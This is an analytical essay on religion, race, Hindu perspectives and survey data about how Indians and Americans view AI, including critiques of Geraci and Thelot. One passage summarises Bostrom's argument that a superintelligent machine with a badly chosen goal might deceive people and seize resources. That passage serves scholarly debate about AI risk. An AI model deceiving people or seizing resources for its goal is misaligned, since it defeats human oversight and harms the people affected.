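Ali finds the same gap in Geraci's account of the purified body. Geraci notices that an uploaded mind leaves its body behind, but he overlooks the loss of skin, which people have long used to mark race. Colonial thinkers associated Europeans with reason and other peoples with the body, so a plan to keep the mind and discard the body has a racial history as well as a Christian one.

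Ali makes a more specific complaint about Geraci's treatment of Islam. He argues that medieval Christendom defined itself against Muslims, whom Christian writers sometimes cast as the armies of the Antichrist. The monk Joachim of Fiore, whose division of history into three ages influenced later ideas of progress, saw the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and hoped to free Jerusalem. Geraci draws on a history of technology that covers Joachim but never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be. Geraci takes Buddhism, Shinto and Hinduism seriously as living traditions but treats Islam mainly as a source of old ideas about alchemy and artificial people.

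Ali builds his own theory on this. Europeans once ranked themselves as human and other peoples as less than human. As other peoples contest that ranking, transhumanism supplies a new one, with enhanced people above ordinary humans and white people on top again. Ali calls this repeated re-ranking "algorithmic racism". He thinks white anxiety about losing power makes transhumanism feel urgent, though he doesn't claim it is the only cause. He also thinks talk of existential risk from AI helps the West stay in charge.

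Ali is more convincing about what Geraci left out than about why transhumanism exists. That most transhumanists are white men doesn't show that they want immortality to stay ahead of everybody else, because a fear of death would be enough to explain the desire. Ali also traces white crises back more than a century, so almost any new technology would coincide with one. Indian transhumanists have no obvious interest in white supremacy, although Ali could reply that elites in former colonies often adopt Western ambitions.

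Ali's point about Islam matters even more in India, which has one of the largest Muslim populations in the world. The publisher's summary goes from "Indian scientists and futurists" to "traditional Hindu values" in one sentence. Treating Hindu values as representative of all Indian values would repeat the mistake Ali found in the Western "we."

Geraci took the criticism well. In their introduction to the published symposium, he and Robinson call it a "powerful remonstrance" and say it shows how vital critical race theory is to their field.

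Geraci's essay for the International Society for Science and Religion meets part of the objection, though it is not a reply to Ali. He writes that colonial history has a profound influence on religion, science and technology in India, and that working there made him think harder about the politics of research. He says he would be equally interested in what an Indian ethnographer made of American scientists. He admits that words like "westerners" and "Hinduism" are politically naive, but says he will keep using them. The admission is disarming but doesn't solve the problem, and the essay doesn't discuss race or Islam. His description of Indian practices as "local versions of global trends" raises Ali's question again, because someone has to decide which trends are global.

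### Indian fears of AI

In the yuga cycle, a golden age follows every dark one, so Hindus might seem to have little use for stories in which AI destroys humanity for good. The nearest thing to support for this idea is Katir's (2026) essay for the magazine *Hinduism Today*, *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*. Katir accepts that autonomous weapons could escalate a war within minutes, or that terrorists could get an AI model to create a highly contagious bioweapon. But he considers such a catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because he believes the gods steer the world as captains steer a ship.

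The essay is a good example of the revision Geraci describes. Like Kurzweil, Katir believes in exponential progress, which he illustrates with AI victories from chess in 1997 to the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But he gives the story a different ending, in which machines do most of the work and devout Hindus use their free time for worship, pilgrimage and above all meditation. Katir expects most people to be there through reincarnation, so nobody needs to upload a mind to see this future. However, he writes from California, so his essay is evidence of how a Hindu can adapt the American story, but not of what people in India believe.

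Katir adds that humanity has survived gunpowder, the Industrial Revolution and the nuclear bomb. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because only a species that has survived so far can make the argument. He also says the nuclear threat remains "horrifyingly real", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gods can be trusted to keep us away from disaster.

Chinmay Pandya, writing for the Future of Life Institute, also draws on Hinduism but reaches a gloomier conclusion. He helps to lead a large Hindu movement and is pro vice-chancellor of a university in northern India. He expects AI to improve medicine, farming and education, but his biggest worry is that algorithms written by AI will control everything. For Pandya, free will is central to spiritual growth and to responsibility for one's karma, so a machine that takes decisions away from people could keep them from liberation.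 He also thinks human beings are slowly becoming irrelevant. Katir sees the end of work as a chance to meditate, whereas Pandya foresees many disillusioned people who don't know whether their existence matters.

Pandya fears something close to the kind of doom narrative in which humanity loses control but survives, although he thinks cooperation can prevent it. His publisher works to reduce extreme risks from technology, which may have influenced what he chose to discuss. The writer Rajiv Malhotra also warns that AI could do severe harm, but to India in particular.

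The film *Kalki 2898 AD* (2024) moves parts of the Mahabharata, an ancient Hindu epic, to a futuristic wasteland and explores a messiah, sin and redemption, according to the conference paper *Religion and science fiction in contemporary India* (2025). The paper describes the film's apocalypse as driven by climate. The film is therefore evidence that Indian popular culture can imagine the end of the world, but not that it fears AI.

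### What surveys find

A few authors and one film are enough to disprove the claim that Indians have no dark visions of the future, but not to show how common such visions are. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares 25 countries. The survey asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Interviewers questioned a national sample in India face to face in early 2025. The American figures on feelings and awareness come from 5,023 adults who answered online or by telephone that June, and the figure on trust comes from a separate survey in March.

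| Response | India (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 19 | 50 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 39 | 38 |
| More excited than concerned | 16 | 10 |
| No answer about feelings | 26 | 1 |
| Had heard or read a lot about AI | 14 | 47 |
| Had heard or read a little | 32 | 48 |
| Trusted own country to regulate AI effectively | 89 | 44 |

Americans were far more likely than Indians to be mainly concerned about AI, but Indians were only slightly more likely to be mainly excited. Part of the difference is that a quarter of the Indians gave no answer. Among those who answered, about 26 percent were mainly concerned, still only half the American share. But nearly four in five of them were at least as concerned as excited.

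Only 46 percent of Indian respondents said they had heard even a little about AI, but 74 percent said how they felt about it, so more than a quarter of the sample described their feelings about something they had not reported hearing of. The questionnaire explained that AI learns tasks people normally do, such as recognising speech, and some people may have reacted to that description. The figure for trust is even harder to interpret. At least 43 percent of the sample trusted India to regulate AI without having said they had heard of it, which probably reflects confidence in the country more than any view of the technology.

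The 2025 edition of a survey by the polling company Ipsos covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly* reports that 65 percent of the Indians in that survey were excited about AI and 66 percent were nervous, so at least 31 percent were both. In a later report on India, Ipsos (2026) found that over 80 percent of consumers said they understood what AI is. That is so far from Pew's figures on awareness that Ipsos and Pew must have questioned very different groups of Indians.

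Although Indians are usually more relaxed than Americans about AI in daily life, they are more worried about losing their jobs to it. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that two-thirds of internet users surveyed in India thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States.

How a survey question is framed also affects the headline. In September 2026, two surveys of 37 countries appeared within a week. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, described pessimism about work and inequality, while Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism outweighed concern.

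### Religion, income, hopes of development or the media

Religion is a poor explanation of these differences. If a Christian heritage made people worry about AI, Kenyans, most of whom are Christians, should be very worried. But only 31 percent told Pew they were mainly concerned, compared with 50 percent of Italians and 48 percent of Brazilians. South Korea, where Christians are a large minority, had the lowest figure, at 16 percent. The survey's breakdowns by age, gender, education and internet use don't compare Hindus with other Indians, so they can't show whether religion matters within India.

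American opinion has also changed too fast for religion to be the main cause. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. It was 52 percent again in June 2026, when only 9 percent were mainly excited. The Christian idea of history did not suddenly become more influential in 2023. Geraci's theory also connects that idea with a hope of salvation, but most Americans do not seem hopeful about AI.

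Income is a better explanation for the differences between countries. Lippert reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, and *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people there are also more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries such as India. Perhaps people with comfortable jobs feel they have more to lose. But concern was lower in rich South Korea than in India in 2025, and it is almost as high in Brazil as in the much richer United States.

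Media exposure is hard to separate from income, because people in richer countries have generally heard more about AI. Greater awareness also often goes with greater enthusiasm. In South Korea, Poushter and colleagues found that 39 percent of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. More news could therefore make Indians keener on AI, though much would depend on whether that news was about, for example, layoffs or a helpful farming app.

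Hopes for development may explain some of the Indian optimism. Ipsos (2026) found that 71 percent of Indians, but 34 percent of Americans, thought AI's potential benefits to society far outweighed its environmental harm. This fits the old Indian hope that Geraci found among engineers in Bangalore, that science would serve the nation. But people can value AI's benefits without thinking about economic growth, so the figure is only indirect evidence.

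Of the four explanations, income best fits the gap between India and America. I would rank religion last, but we lack data on individual believers.

Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed opinions in 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation, and the rest was among people living in the same country. Any such ranking of countries therefore explains little, and theories of what "Indians" or "Americans" think about AI should be treated with caution.

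### Where a fear comes from

Pandya's reasons for worrying about AI are Hindu, so a fear of losing control to machines doesn't have to come from the Book of Revelation. But in *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot treats Western warnings about AI as largely inherited from religion. Thelot describes a pattern common to stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue and a perfect new age. In the AI version, the imperfect human body is part of the corrupt present, and the saviour is the researcher who gives a superintelligent machine the right goals. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy".

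A fear shaped by a religious story may still be justified. A villager who grew up with the story of Noah may be too quick to fear floods, but somebody still has to check whether the dam above the village is cracked. Judging fears of AI likewise requires examining the arguments for them, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal might deceive people and seize resources to achieve it. Thelot summarises this argument and compares it with scripture, but doesn't identify a false step in it.

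The pattern is also broad enough to fit real dangers. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and asteroids do hit the Earth.

A more modest argument would work better. If people expect a catastrophe only because their culture taught them to, their confidence is no evidence that it will happen, and a long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust new ones. That record is somewhat biased, since nobody would survive to add a correct prediction of human extinction. But the argument removes only one reason for believing in the danger. It gives no reason to think AI is safe, and it applies equally to the paradise that Moravec and Kurzweil promise.

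Geraci avoids the mistake by not judging whether the promises will come true. Ali comes closer to making it because he wants to assess talk of existential risk through politics instead of philosophy or science, and a warning can be correct even if it is useful to powerful people. Katir's case is different because he offers the gods as his actual reason for optimism. A reader who doesn't believe in them can set that reason aside without asking where the belief came from.

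Thelot makes a stronger objection in asking who would be saved. The best-known prophets of a machine paradise are mostly Western men, and it might be open only to people who could afford the technology. The question is fair wherever the idea of such a paradise came from, and Geraci asks a version of it when he doubts that the inventors of Moravec's robots would share the profits.
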